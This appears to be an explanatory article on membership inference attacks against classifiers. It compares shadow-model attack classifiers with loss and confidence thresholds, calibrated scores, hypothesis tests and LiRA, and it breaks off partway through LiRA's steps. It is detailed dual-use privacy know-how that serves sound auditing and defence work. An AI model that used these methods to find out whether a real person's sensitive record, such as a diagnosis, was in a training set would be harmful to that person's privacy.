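# Classifier-based and statistic-based membership inference: how the two kinds of attack work and why likelihood tests often win

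## What a membership inference attack does and how it is scored

In a membership inference attack, the attacker guesses whether a particular record was in a machine-learning model's training data. The attacker already has the record, such as a patient's chart, and can send inputs to the model and see its outputs. Privacy auditors run the same attacks and use the success rate to measure how much a model leaks.

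Membership inference was applied to DNA before it was applied to neural networks. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed how to tell whether a pooled sample contains a particular person's DNA, even when that person supplied less than 0.1% of the sample. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, attacked classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into classes, to tell whether a particular record was in their training data. On models trained on 10,000 shopping records, their attack reached a median accuracy of 94% for Google's cloud service and 74% for Amazon's, while random guessing would score 50%.

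Two families of attack have since developed. In one, the attacker trains a second model, an attack classifier, to distinguish training records from other records by the target model's outputs on them. In the other, the attacker computes a number from the output and either compares it with a threshold or applies a statistical test to it. Most of the strongest attacks on classification models belong to the second family. Explaining why requires care, because the two families usually differ in several ways at once.

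### Why membership can be sensitive

The attacker already has the record, so a successful attack reveals only that the record was in the training set. This can do harm when everyone in the training set shares a sensitive trait. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a certain disease, for instance to work out the right dose of a medicine, then anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set also learns that the person has the disease. Shokri and colleagues' attack was over 70% accurate on models trained on Texas hospital discharge records.

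The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gives a similar example in *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI*. A model that predicts when patients will go home could reveal that a named person had stayed in one of the participating hospitals during data collection. The regulator considers revealing membership a small risk when the training set is a broad sample of the public, but a serious one when it consists of people with HIV or dementia.

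Some researchers doubt that membership inference is a real threat outside the laboratory. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, argue that an attacker can be certain of someone's confidential attribute only if the training data cover the whole population, since otherwise the data might contain a different person with the same known details. But if the data cover everyone, membership is no secret. The argument is strongest where the sensitive attribute varies within the dataset. It seems weaker for a dataset of HIV patients only, where membership alone reveals the diagnosis. The argument concerns how much harm an attack does and doesn't settle which attack detects members better.

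### The membership game

Researchers define success through a game between a challenger and an attacker. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) gave an early formal version, which *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) adapted as follows.

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from a population of records and trains a model on it. This is the target model.
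2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On one side of the coin, the challenger picks a record from the training set, a member. On the other, the challenger draws a fresh record from the same population that is not in the training set, a non-member.
3. The attacker receives the record together with its correct label.
4. The attacker may query the target model and draw further records from the population, and then guesses which way the coin fell.

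Members and non-members have to come from the same population. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the danger with a dataset in which all members are red and all non-members are blue. An attacker could identify the members by color without learning anything from the model.

Ye and colleagues also show that what "success" measures depends on which parts of the game the challenger holds fixed. If every round draws a new model and a new record, success is an average over all models and people. If the model is fixed, success measures how much that model leaks. If one person's record is fixed and the model is retrained many times, success measures that person's exposure, which can be far above the average.

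### What the attacker reads from the model

A classifier computes one raw score for each class, z₁ to zₙ. The softmax function turns these scores into the outputs the user receives, pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ)). The outputs are positive and add up to 1, so people read them as probabilities. The output for the record's true label is the confidence, p, and the loss is −log p. A confidence of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6.

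Training adjusts the model to lower its loss on the training records, so members tend to have lower losses than non-members. Every attack discussed here exploits some form of that difference. The crudest attack guesses "member" whenever the model classifies the record correctly. Li, Li and Ribeiro (2021) show in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* that if the model's accuracy is g higher on training data than on new data, this guess is right with probability (1 + g)/2. Their models for CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, averaged 98.4% accuracy on training images and 36.6% on new ones. The formula gives an attack accuracy of 80.9%, and they measured 80.8%.

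Those models had heavily memorised their training data. The signal is fainter in a model that generalises well, and it also depends on how difficult the record is. A model may give a low loss to a clear photograph of a horse that it never trained on, and a high loss to a blurred one that it did train on.

The attacker needs to know what members look like, but the target model's training set is secret. Shokri and colleagues worked around this with shadow models. The attacker gathers data similar to the target's and trains several models on it in the same way as the target, so the members of each shadow model's training set are known. Classifier-based attacks can use shadow models to produce labelled training examples, and statistic-based attacks can use them to estimate how a statistic such as the loss is distributed among members and among non-members.

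### Counting hits and false alarms

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack correctly flags as members. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct guesses on a test set that is half members and half non-members, which works out as (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2. Yeom and colleagues use the "advantage", TPR minus FPR, which carries the same information on a scale where guessing scores zero. (Li and colleagues use the word for accuracy minus one half, so their figures are half as large.)

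Most attacks give each record a score and call it a member if the score exceeds a threshold the attacker chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more members but also wrongly flags more non-members. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate (TPR) against the false positive rate (FPR) at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

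For years, balanced accuracy was the usual way to report results. Carlini and colleagues object to it with two hypothetical attacks. Attack A knows for certain the membership status of 0.1% of users and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B is right with probability 50.05% about each user. Both have the same accuracy, since A's is 0.001 × 100% + 0.999 × 50% = 50.05%.

Suppose there are 100,000 members and 100,000 non-members. A can name 100 members without a single mistake. B flags about 50,050 members along with 49,950 non-members and offers no means of telling them apart, so nobody on B's list has much to fear. The difference appears only when the attacker has to keep false alarms rare:

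| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 50.05% | 50.05% |
| AUC | about 50.1% | 50.05% |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| TPR at 0.001% FPR | 0.101% | 0.001% |

Carlini and colleagues put A's AUC at about 51%, which is too high by this arithmetic, but a corrected figure strengthens their case that the AUC also barely reflects the difference. The AUC averages the true positive rate over all false positive rates, and more than half of it typically comes from the region where the attack wrongly flags over half of the non-members.

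The same thing happens with real attacks. Carlini and colleagues trained a model on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, and kept another 25,000 as non-members. They then ran the simplest loss attack, which guesses "member" when the loss is below a threshold. Its balanced accuracy was 60%. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack ranks as most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it was right every time. The attack could recognise non-members but could not reliably identify members, and at an FPR of 0.1% its TPR was 0%.

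For this reason, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and drawing the ROC curve on logarithmic axes so that the low end is visible. Jebreel and colleagues call this a recent consensus but think it is still too lenient. In practice, non-members far outnumber members, so even a low FPR can produce many false alarms. For example, if an attack has a TPR of 2% at an FPR of 0.1%, 95% of the records it flags in a balanced test set are members. If only one record in ten is a member, that figure drops to 69%.

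Such a number may not carry over to an actual attack for two more reasons. Ye and colleagues point out that evaluators often find the threshold for a given FPR by trying every value on the test data, which a real attacker cannot do. And in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), the set of records flagged at extremely low FPR changed considerably from run to run, although the overall ranking of records stayed informative. A low FPR also matters less to some users, such as a copyright holder who is searching for every work a developer may have used and would rather check some false alarms than miss a match. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports the opposite measure, the share of non-members an attack can rule out while missing almost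 no members.

### Two separate questions about any attack

An attacker can get a decision rule in two ways. One is to train an attack classifier on shadow-model outputs, so that it learns the boundary from them. The other is to choose a statistic in advance, usually the confidence or the loss, and apply a threshold or a statistical test to it.

A different matter is how finely the rule adapts to the record. Li and colleagues name attacks by this property: a "global" attack has one rule for all records, a "class" attack has one for each label, and an "instance" attack has one for each record. Their catalogue lists the method, neural network or threshold, in a separate column. Crossing the two properties gives six combinations:

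| | One rule for all | One rule per class | One rule per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | One network that takes the three highest probabilities | Shokri and colleagues: one attack classifier per class | Rare; the classifier needs information specific to the record |
| Threshold or test | Yeom and colleagues: one loss threshold | A separate loss threshold for each label | The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues |

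LiRA compares a record's score with the scores the same record gets from shadow models trained with and without it. It differs from the attack of Shokri and colleagues in both its row and its column of the table. If LiRA does better, we can't tell from that result alone whether the statistical test or the per-record comparison explains the difference.

Papers often fail to separate the two properties. Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*, divide attacks into "binary classifier based" and "metric based", which concerns only the first property. Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, make nearly the same division but present per-record calibration as a refinement of statistical attacks. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) puts neural-network, threshold,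 adaptive-threshold and likelihood-ratio attacks in a single list, as if they differed in only one property. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) groups the attack of Shokri and colleagues with LiRA as having per-example thresholds, although the rules in Shokri's attack vary only by class.

Papers disagree on whether metric-based attacks need shadow models. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Attacks*, write that these attacks need none, while according to *Membership-Doctor* (2022) they need one and skip only the attack classifier. Each description fits some attacks, since an attacker can set a threshold with or without shadow models.

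An attack can adapt to each record through either its threshold or its score. Suppose one attack subtracts from each record's loss the average loss that record gets from shadow models trained without it, then applies the same threshold to every record. It makes exactly the same decisions as an attack that leaves the loss alone and raises each record's threshold by that average. This is why Chen and colleagues can list LiRA as having a "static threshold" even though it scores each record using shadow models' results on that same record. Below, "classifier-based" and "statistic-based" refer only to how an attack gets its decision rule, and an attack counts as per-record whether it adjusts the score or the threshold.

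## Attacks that train a classifier on shadow-model outputs

Classifier-based attacks build on one that Shokri and colleagues published in 2016. They trained a neural network on shadow-model outputs to distinguish members from non-members, rather than writing a rule by hand, because the way a model's outputs differ between the two groups varies with the model and the data.

### Finding data for the shadow models

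Shadow models need training data that resemble the target's. In the easiest case, the attacker has real records from the same population. Shokri and colleagues assume that none of these records were in the target's training set. This is the hardest version for the attacker, since any overlap would help.

An attacker with less information might have a noisy copy of such data, which Shokri and colleagues simulated by randomly altering 10% or 20% of the features in their records. Or the attacker might know only how common each feature is in the population, and build synthetic records by drawing each feature independently. These records lose the links between features, so a synthetic shopper who buys nappies is no more likely than the others to buy baby food.

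An attacker with no data at all can use the target model to generate some:

1. Pick a class and start from a random record.
2. Change a number of randomly chosen features and ask the target how probable the class now is. Keep the change if the probability has not fallen.
3. After ten rejected changes in a row, halve the number of features to change. In the shopping experiment, where records have 600 yes-or-no features, this number started at 128 and could shrink to 4.
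4. Once the target ranks the class first with a probability above 0.2, accept the record at random, with a chance equal to that probability. Otherwise keep searching.

Generating each synthetic shopping record took 156 queries on average. Shokri and colleagues warn that the method may not work for high-resolution images, because a random search is unlikely to find any that the target model classifies with high confidence.

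The attacker trains each shadow model on some of the records made this way and holds others out. The target gives a fairly high probability to every record in both groups, so the attack classifier has to find a subtler difference between them than whether a prediction is confident.

### From shadow models to labelled examples

For each shadow model, the attacker draws a training set and a separate test set of the same size. The sets for different shadow models may overlap. The attacker then trains the shadow model with the same algorithm and architecture as the target. If the attacker doesn't know these because a commercial service trained the target, the attacker can train the shadow model with the same service.

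Next, the attacker queries each shadow model with its own training set and labels the output vectors "in", then queries it with its test set and labels those vectors "out". An output vector contains the probability of every class, so it has 100 entries if there are 100 classes.

If each of k shadow models has n members and n non-members, together they give 2kn vectors, half labelled "in" and half "out". For the shopping data, Shokri and colleagues used 20 shadow models with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members each, which gives 400,000 vectors.

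### Training and using the attack networks

Shokri and colleagues split the labelled vectors by the true class of the record and train a separate attack network on each part. With 100 classes, the 400,000 shopping vectors give each network about 4,000 examples on average. They split the data because the output vector depends heavily on the true class. For instance, a model may spread its probability over several similar classes for an image of a maple tree but put almost all of it on one class for an image of a bicycle. A single network without the class as an input would have to apply the same rule to both patterns.

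Each attack network is small, with one hidden layer of 64 units and a softmax layer that outputs probabilities for "in" and "out". Shokri and colleagues note that any standard classifier would work, and they also built working attack models with Google's prediction service, which they were attacking.

The training code shows the loss function. Salem (2017), in *classifier.py*, adapted code released by Congzheng Song, one of Shokri's co-authors. Its general training routine minimises cross-entropy, the same loss that classifiers such as the target usually minimise:

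loss = −(1/N) × Σ log qᵢ + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

Here N is the number of vectors and qᵢ is the probability the network gives to the correct answer, "in" or "out", for vector i. The last term penalizes large weights, and its default strength λ is only 10⁻⁷.

To attack the target model, the attacker queries it once with the record and feeds the output vector to the attack network for the record's true class. The network returns a probability that the record was a member of the training set.

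### The original results

Shokri and colleagues report precision, the share of flagged records that are members, and recall, another name for the true positive rate. They tested on equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing has a precision of 0.5.

| Data | What the target model predicts | Shadow models | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | One of 10 classes | 100 | 0.71 to 0.78 |
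| CIFAR-100 images | One of 100 classes | 100 | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| Shopping records | One of 100 shopping styles | 20 | 0.935 |
| Texas hospital stays | One of 100 main procedures | 10 | 0.657 |
| Location check-ins in Bangkok | One of 30 visitor types | 60 | 0.678 |
| MNIST handwritten digits | One of 10 digits | 50 | 0.517 |
| Adult census records | Income above $50,000 or not | 20 | 0.503 |

The CIFAR rows give the median across classes, and the range covers target training sets of different sizes, with smaller sets leaking more. The other rows are for target models trained by Google's service. Shokri and colleagues report accuracy of 94% for Google and 74% for Amazon in their introduction, but these figures match the median precision across classes on the shopping data.

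The attack caught nearly every member in the CIFAR, shopping and location data, with recall close to 1, but it also wrongly flagged many non-members. On a balanced test set, the false positive rate equals recall × (1 − precision) / precision. That is about 7% for the shopping data and about 41% for CIFAR-10, where precision was 0.71.

The attack did best on models that had memorised their training data and had many classes. The CIFAR-100 target, for example, was right on only about 20% of new images. The attack did no better than guessing on the Adult model, which was 84.8% accurate on its training records and 84.2% on new ones. On shopping records, the attack's precision rose from 0.505 with two classes to 0.59 with 20 and 0.935 with 100. The gap between training and test accuracy did not fully explain the leakage, since one of the Amazon models had a larger gap than the Google model but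 leaked less.

The attack also held up fairly well with poor shadow data. On the location records, precision fell from 0.678 with real data to 0.666 with 10% noise and 0.613 with 20%. On the shopping records, shadow models trained on independently drawn features gave a precision of 0.795, with recall still at 0.991. Records generated by querying the target gave a precision of about 0.9, but recall dropped to 0.526. The generated data worked especially badly for a few classes because the target was trained on too few examples of them to classify them confidently.

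### One shadow model and three probabilities

Training 100 shadow models and 100 attack networks takes a lot of computation. In *ML-Leaks*, Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2018) examined how much of this training an attacker could skip. Their simplest classifier-based attack uses one shadow model and one attack network, again with a hidden layer of 64 units. The network's input is the three largest probabilities in the output vector, in descending order, or both probabilities if there are only two classes.

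Sorting the probabilities discards the class names, so one attack network can work on any target, however many classes it has. The attacker doesn't need the record's true label either. Earlier results from Shokri and colleagues had suggested that little accuracy would be lost. Their own attack on a shopping model stayed at 92% accuracy when the model showed only its three largest probabilities, but fell to 66% when it showed only the name of the top class.

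Salem and colleagues compared the two attacks on eight datasets and found very similar performance overall. On CIFAR-100, their attack had a precision and recall of 0.95, while the version with 10 shadow models and 100 attack networks had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.94. Adding more probabilities to the attack's input made little difference on most of the datasets.

Salem and colleagues varied the number of shadow models from one to ten on four datasets and saw no significant change in the attack's performance. Shokri and colleagues had expected more shadow models to make the attack more accurate, since each one supplies more training examples. But one shadow model already supplies thousands of examples to a small network with three inputs, and further models only add more of the same kind.

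They also trained the shadow model on a different dataset from the target's. An attack network trained on the outputs of a model that classified newsgroup posts by topic identified members of a CIFAR-100 image model's training set with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.93. When they plotted the three probabilities for both datasets, members clustered together and so did non-members, with much the same boundary between them. Other pairs of datasets, such as MNIST and shopping records with ten classes, had no clear clusters, and the transfer failed.

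The success with newsgroup posts and images suggests that the attack network learned a general pattern, roughly that members get one large probability and two tiny ones. It was not trained on any images, so it cannot have learned anything about particular ones. The CIFAR-100 target was also 78 percentage points more accurate on its training data than on new data, which made members easy to distinguish from non-members.

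### One network that takes the class label

An attacker can also use the class information without training a separate network for each class. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, used a single attack network with two branches. One branch takes the output vector, and the other takes the true class as a list of zeros with a 1 in that class's position. Further layers combine the branches and return the probability of membership, so the network can learn how the relationship between output vectors and membership varies by class.

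Li and colleagues omit classifiers that take the class label as an input from their comparison because they consider them essentially equivalent to training one classifier per class. The later version of Nasr's attack in *Membership-Doctor* replaces the class label with a single bit that records whether the target model's prediction was correct.

Training maximises the average of log h over members plus the average of log(1 − h) over non-members, where h is the network's membership probability. Apart from the sign and a constant factor, this is the same cross-entropy as before, with both groups weighted equally.

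Nasr and colleagues did not use shadow models in these experiments, although they note that an attacker could. They were testing a defence, so they assumed a strong attacker who already knew part of the target's training set and wanted to identify the rest. The attacker knew 5,000 of the 20,000 members for the shopping data and 25,000 of the 50,000 for CIFAR-100.

Against undefended models, the attack scored 67.6% on the shopping data, 63% on the Texas data, and 53.2% and 54.5% on two CIFAR-100 models. The CIFAR-100 scores are oddly low. The model that gave the 53.2% score was 99% accurate on training images and 44.7% on new ones, so guessing "member" whenever it classifies an image correctly would be right about 77% of the time. Part of the shortfall may come from the scoring, because Nasr and colleagues averaged the attack network's probabilities instead of counting its correct guesses,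 which pulls the score towards 50% when those probabilities are close to 50%.

Poor training of the attack network may be another cause. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, warn that attack networks can understate a model's leakage when the researcher chooses the number of layers or the learning rate badly. A low score may therefore come from a weak attack rather than a safe model. The risk of misreading the score is greatest for someone testing a defence, because they want it to be low.

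### Adding gradients when the attacker has the model itself

The attacks described so far are "black-box", meaning the attacker sees only the model's outputs. In the "white-box" setting, the attacker also has the model's parameters. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) built an attack classifier for this setting in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*. Giving the classifier the outputs of the target's inner layers as well as its final output barely improved the attack, because the final layer already contained the same information about membership.

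Gradients were more useful. The gradient of the loss on a record measures how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Training lowers the loss on the training records until small parameter changes would barely reduce it further, so members tend to have smaller gradients than non-members. This can hold even when the model's outputs for the two groups look alike.

The attack network receives each layer's gradients and output, the final output vector, the true class and the loss. A separate component processes each kind of input, and the network merges the results into one score, h. Nasr and colleagues train it by minimising squared error instead of cross-entropy, with an error of (h − 1)² for each known member and h² for each known non-member.

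They trained it first on known members of the target, about half of the training set, and then on shadow models. The table gives the share of correct guesses on a balanced test set:

| Target model | Output vector only, known members | Gradients, known members | Gradients, one shadow model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 74.2% | 75.1% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 62.2% | 64.3% | 60.9% |
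| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 67.7% | 74.3% | 64.2% |
| Texas hospital stays | 63.0% | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Shopping records | 67.6% | 73.4% | 68.2% |

AlexNet, ResNet and DenseNet are image-classification architectures. In the paper's introduction, gradients raise attack accuracy on DenseNet from 54.5% to 74.3%, but the results table lists the accuracy without gradients as 67.7%, which makes the gain less than seven points. The 54.5% figure matches the one for a different, less accurate DenseNet in the paper on defences.

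The attack scored 3 to 10 points lower with shadow training than when it was trained on the target's own members. On the CIFAR-100 models, the gradient attack with a shadow model did worse than the plain output attack with known members. The CIFAR-100 experiment also favored shadow training, because the dataset has too few images for separate training sets and the shadow model's data overlapped with the target's. A shadow model's gradients evidently differ enough from the target's that some of what the attack network learns doesn't carry over.

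### What the attack classifier cannot use

In all the shadow-trained versions, the attacker pools the outputs of every record into one training set, or one per class. For example, Salem's (2017) *deeplearning.py* stacks the output vectors for members and non-members in one array and the matching one and zero labels in another. It does not store which record produced which vector.

The attack classifier takes as input the output vector for a record and, in some versions, the record's class. Carlini and colleagues write Shokri's attack as g(f(x), y), where f(x) is the target's output for record x, y is the true class and g is the attack network. They say it accounts for how hard a class is, but not for how hard an individual record is. Nasr and colleagues write their attack on output vectors as a function of the record, the class and the output, but their network has no branch for the record's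 features.

Suppose a target model gives the same output vector for two photographs of horses, with a probability of 0.9 for "horse". The first photograph is clear, and models that never trained on it typically give it 0.97. The second is blurred, and models that never trained on it typically give it 0.3. The target's output is therefore strong evidence that it trained on the blurred photograph. It is not strong evidence that the target trained on the clear one, and may even count slightly against membership. An attack classifier gets the same input for both photographs, so it has to return the same answer.

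The attacker may well have had the missing information. In the shopping experiment, the 400,000 labelled vectors came from at most 187,324 records, an average of more than two per record. Some records must have been in the training set of one shadow model and the test set of another. Comparing the two models' outputs on such a record would have shown how training on it changes the output. The classifier cannot make this comparison once the vectors are pooled. More shadow models would supply more such pairs, but pooling would discard those too.

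Gradients give the classifier much more information about how the target model currently behaves on a record, but none about how it would behave if it hadn't been trained on that record.

An attacker could instead build a separate attack for each record. Li and colleagues describe an attack by Long and colleagues that trains k pairs of shadow models, with the record in the training data of only one model in each pair. The attacker then checks whether the target's output vector is closer to those of the models that trained on the record or those that did not. Each shadow model gives only one example for that record, so 20 pairs yield 40 examples, compared with 400,000 in the pooled shopping attack, which is very little data for training a neural network. Long and colleagues tried two versions, and the more effective one simply measured the distance between probability vectors, using a standard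 formula called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

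## Attacks that threshold or test a statistic

Long and colleagues measured the distance between probability vectors, which requires no trained attack network. Most statistic-based attacks need only a single number from the target model, such as the loss or the confidence.

Some of these attacks use shadow models to estimate which values the statistic normally takes. For example, an attacker might collect the losses of ten shadow models on a photograph they had not trained on, then average the losses or fit a curve to them, without training an attack classifier. Several papers call shadow models used this way "reference models".

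In the formulas below, p is the target's confidence, ℓ = −log p is its loss, and all logarithms are natural.

### One loss threshold for every record

The simplest rule has a single threshold c:

member if ℓ < c

Carlini and colleagues credit this attack to Yeom and colleagues, who analysed two similar attacks. One assumes that the loss never exceeds a bound B, and guesses "non-member" with probability ℓ/B. Its advantage (TPR minus FPR) equals the average loss on new records minus the average loss on training records, all divided by B. If the loss is 0 for a correct classification and 1 for a wrong one, this rule becomes the crude attack described earlier, which guesses "member" for every correctly classified record.

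The other version is for regression models, which predict a number instead of a class. Suppose the model's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_S on training records and a larger one, σ_D, on new records. The attacker computes the error on the record and picks whichever distribution makes it more probable. The two curves cross at plus and minus

e = σ_D × √( 2 log(σ_D/σ_S) / ((σ_D/σ_S)² − 1) )

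so the attacker guesses "member" when the error is smaller than e in size. If σ_S is 1 and σ_D is 2, e is about 1.36. The rule then catches 83% of members and wrongly flags 50% of non-members.

Developers often publish only one standard error. Yeom and colleagues suggest that attackers either use it as the threshold or, if they know the training algorithm, train models on fresh samples and measure both standard deviations. The second option is an early use of shadow models to estimate distributions.

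For a classifier, the attacker still has to choose c. In Attack P, Ye and colleagues do this without shadow models. The attacker runs population records through the target model and sets c so that a chosen share α of them have a loss of c or less. With 1,000 population records and α = 1%, c is the tenth-lowest loss. Nearly all records drawn from a large population are non-members, so the attack's false positive rate should be close to α.

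### One threshold per class

Shokri and colleagues trained a separate attack network for each class. Song and Mittal replace each of those networks with one number:

member if p ≥ τ_y

τ_y is the threshold for the record's true class y. To set it, the attacker trains a shadow model, collects its confidence on its own members and non-members of class y, and chooses the value that separates the two groups with the highest accuracy. Suppose the members' confidences are 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.70, and the non-members' are 0.92, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40. A threshold of 0.95 classifies seven of the eight correctly.

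Setting a separate threshold for each class comes closest to a classifier among the statistic-based attacks, because the attacker fits the thresholds to the same labelled outputs that Shokri's attack networks train on. But the attack fits only one number per class, so a poor choice of layers or learning rate can't weaken it. Ye and colleagues describe a variant, Attack S, that sets each class's threshold so that only a share α of the shadow models' non-members have a loss below it. The attacker can then choose a false positive rate in advance by setting α.

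Song and Mittal apply the same method to two other statistics. One is the entropy of the output vector, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is near 0 when the model puts almost all its probability on one class. Members tend to have low entropy. However, entropy ignores the true label, so a confident wrong answer looks just like a confident right one. Song and Mittal therefore designed a modified entropy:

−(1 − p) log p − Σ pᵢ log(1 − pᵢ), summing over every class i except the true one

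Modified entropy falls as the probability of the true class rises, and rises with the probability of any wrong class. If a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the ordinary entropy is 0.39 whichever class is correct. The modified entropy is 0.016 if the first class is correct and 4.9 if the second is.

### One threshold per record

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, derived the best possible attack under an assumption about training. They assumed that training is random and produces a model with parameters θ with probability proportional to

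e^(−(sum of the training losses)/T)

where T, the "temperature", controls how random training is. Now take a record z and hold the rest of the training set fixed. The probability of getting θ with z in the training set, divided by the probability without it, has the logarithm

(τ(z) − ℓ(θ, z)) / T

Everything about the other records cancels. The threshold τ(z) comes from the losses on z of models that did not train on it:

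τ(z) = −T × log( average of e^(−loss on z / T) over those models )

τ(z) is a kind of average that gives more weight to low losses. If T is 1 and z has losses of 0.1 and 2 under two such models, τ(z) is about 0.65, while the plain mean is 1.05. A target loss below τ(z) is evidence of membership, and a loss above it is evidence against.

This formula depends on the target model only through the model's loss on z. Sablayrolles and colleagues conclude that an attacker who sees the model's parameters has no advantage over one who sees only the loss. Jebreel and colleagues cite this as one reason they study only black-box attacks.

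The conclusion depends on the assumption about training and on an accurate value of τ(z), which is hard to get. Nasr and colleagues' gradient attack clearly beat Song and Mittal's class thresholds on the shopping data, though the two were almost equal on a CIFAR-100 model. This is consistent with the theory because a class threshold only crudely approximates τ(z).

Sablayrolles and colleagues turned the formula into two practical attacks. If τ is the same for every record, the result is the plain loss threshold. They remarked that, as far as they knew, nobody had proposed estimating that threshold on public data and using it for membership inference. If τ varies by record, the score is

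τ(z) − ℓ

To estimate τ(z) for a CIFAR-10 model, they took 30,000 images and trained 30 shadow models, each on 15,000 of them. Each image was in the training set of about 15 models and absent from that of the other 15. For each image, they chose the threshold that best separated the two groups of losses. Carlini and colleagues describe this threshold as lying near the midpoint of the average losses:

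τ(z) ≈ (mean IN loss + mean OUT loss) / 2

The midpoint differs from the τ(z) in the theory, which uses only models that did not train on the record. It is a sensible threshold for getting as many guesses right as possible, but computing it requires models trained on the record.

### Subtracting the average OUT score

An attacker can avoid training on the tested record by using only OUT models. Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, subtract from the target's score the average score that other models give the same record:

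calibrated score = s(target, z) − average of s(g, z) over shadow models g

The attack then applies one threshold to the calibrated scores of all records. If s is the log of the confidence, the calibrated score is the mean OUT loss minus the target's loss.

For example, the target gave both horse photographs from the previous section a confidence of 0.9, while models trained on neither typically gave the clear one 0.97 and the blurred one 0.3. The calibrated scores are log 0.9 − log 0.97 = −0.07 for the clear photograph and log 0.9 − log 0.3 = 1.10 for the blurred one. Any threshold between these values flags only the blurred one as a member.

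Watson and colleagues apply the same subtraction to two other scores. One is the negative of the gradient's size, so smaller gradients score higher. The other is the log of the highest probability in the output, which does not require the true label. They used a single shadow model in most of their experiments. To set the threshold, they split their public data into pretend members and pretend non-members and chose the value that distinguished them most accurately. This value was often just above zero, such as 0.0001, and they suggest using a value like that as a default.

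They also offer a version that takes less computation, for attackers who have the target's parameters. The attacker copies the target and continues training the copy on other data from the same population. Networks trained this way tend to forget some of their original training examples, especially unusual ones, so the copy can stand in for a model that never trained on the record. If the target scores much better on the record than the copy does, the record was probably a member.

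### A one-sided test against OUT models

The average of a record's losses on the OUT models does not show how much those losses vary, so a calibrated score of 1 may be unusual for one record and ordinary for another. Ye and colleagues' Attack R uses all of the OUT losses instead of just their mean.

The attack is a hypothesis test. The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that the target did not train on the record. The attacker rejects it if the target's loss would be unusually low for such a model:

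1. Choose a false positive rate α.
2. Train shadow models on samples from the population that do not contain the record.
3. Measure the record's loss on each of them.
4. Set the threshold c_α for this record so that a share α of those losses are at or below it.
5. Guess "member" if the target's loss is at or below c_α.

With 100 shadow models and α = 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest loss. The test is one-sided because only unusually low losses count as evidence of membership. If a model did not train on this record, its loss should fall below the threshold 5% of the time. A midpoint or a calibrated score does not guarantee this rate.

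Very small values of α are difficult because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, N shadow models cannot support an exact test below a false positive rate of 1/N. For example, 256 models cannot reach 0.1%. Ye and colleagues smooth the distribution of losses to avoid this limit, and they used 999 models for their main comparison.

In Attack D, Ye and colleagues make the threshold depend on the target model as well as the record. The attacker labels population records with the target's output probabilities, trains new models on them (a process called distillation), and sets the threshold from the tested record's losses on those models. The distilled models should behave much like models trained on the target's training data without the tested record. However, the attacker has to train a new set of them for every target.

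### LiRA step by step

Attack R checks only whether a loss would be unusual for a non-member. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) also checks whether the loss would be likely for a member.

Carlini and colleagues start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. It says that, for any given false positive rate, the most powerful test between two hypotheses puts a threshold on their likelihood ratio. For membership inference, this is the probability of obtaining the target model by training with the record, divided by the probability of obtaining it by training without the record. Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a whole neural network, so LiRA replaces the model with one number, its logit-scaled confidence on the record:

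φ(p) = log( p / (1 − p) )

The logit scale runs from minus infinity to plus infinity. A confidence of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. Carlini and colleagues use it because, across shadow models, these values are roughly normally distributed, while confidences and losses are not.

In its full "online" form, the algorithm works as follows for a record x with true label y:

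1. Start two empty lists, one for IN scores and one for OUT scores.
2. Draw a random dataset from the population.
3. Train a shadow model on that dataset with the record added. Compute its confidence on the record, apply φ, and add the result to the IN list.
4. Train another shadow model on the same dataset without the record, and add its score to the OUT list.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 N times.
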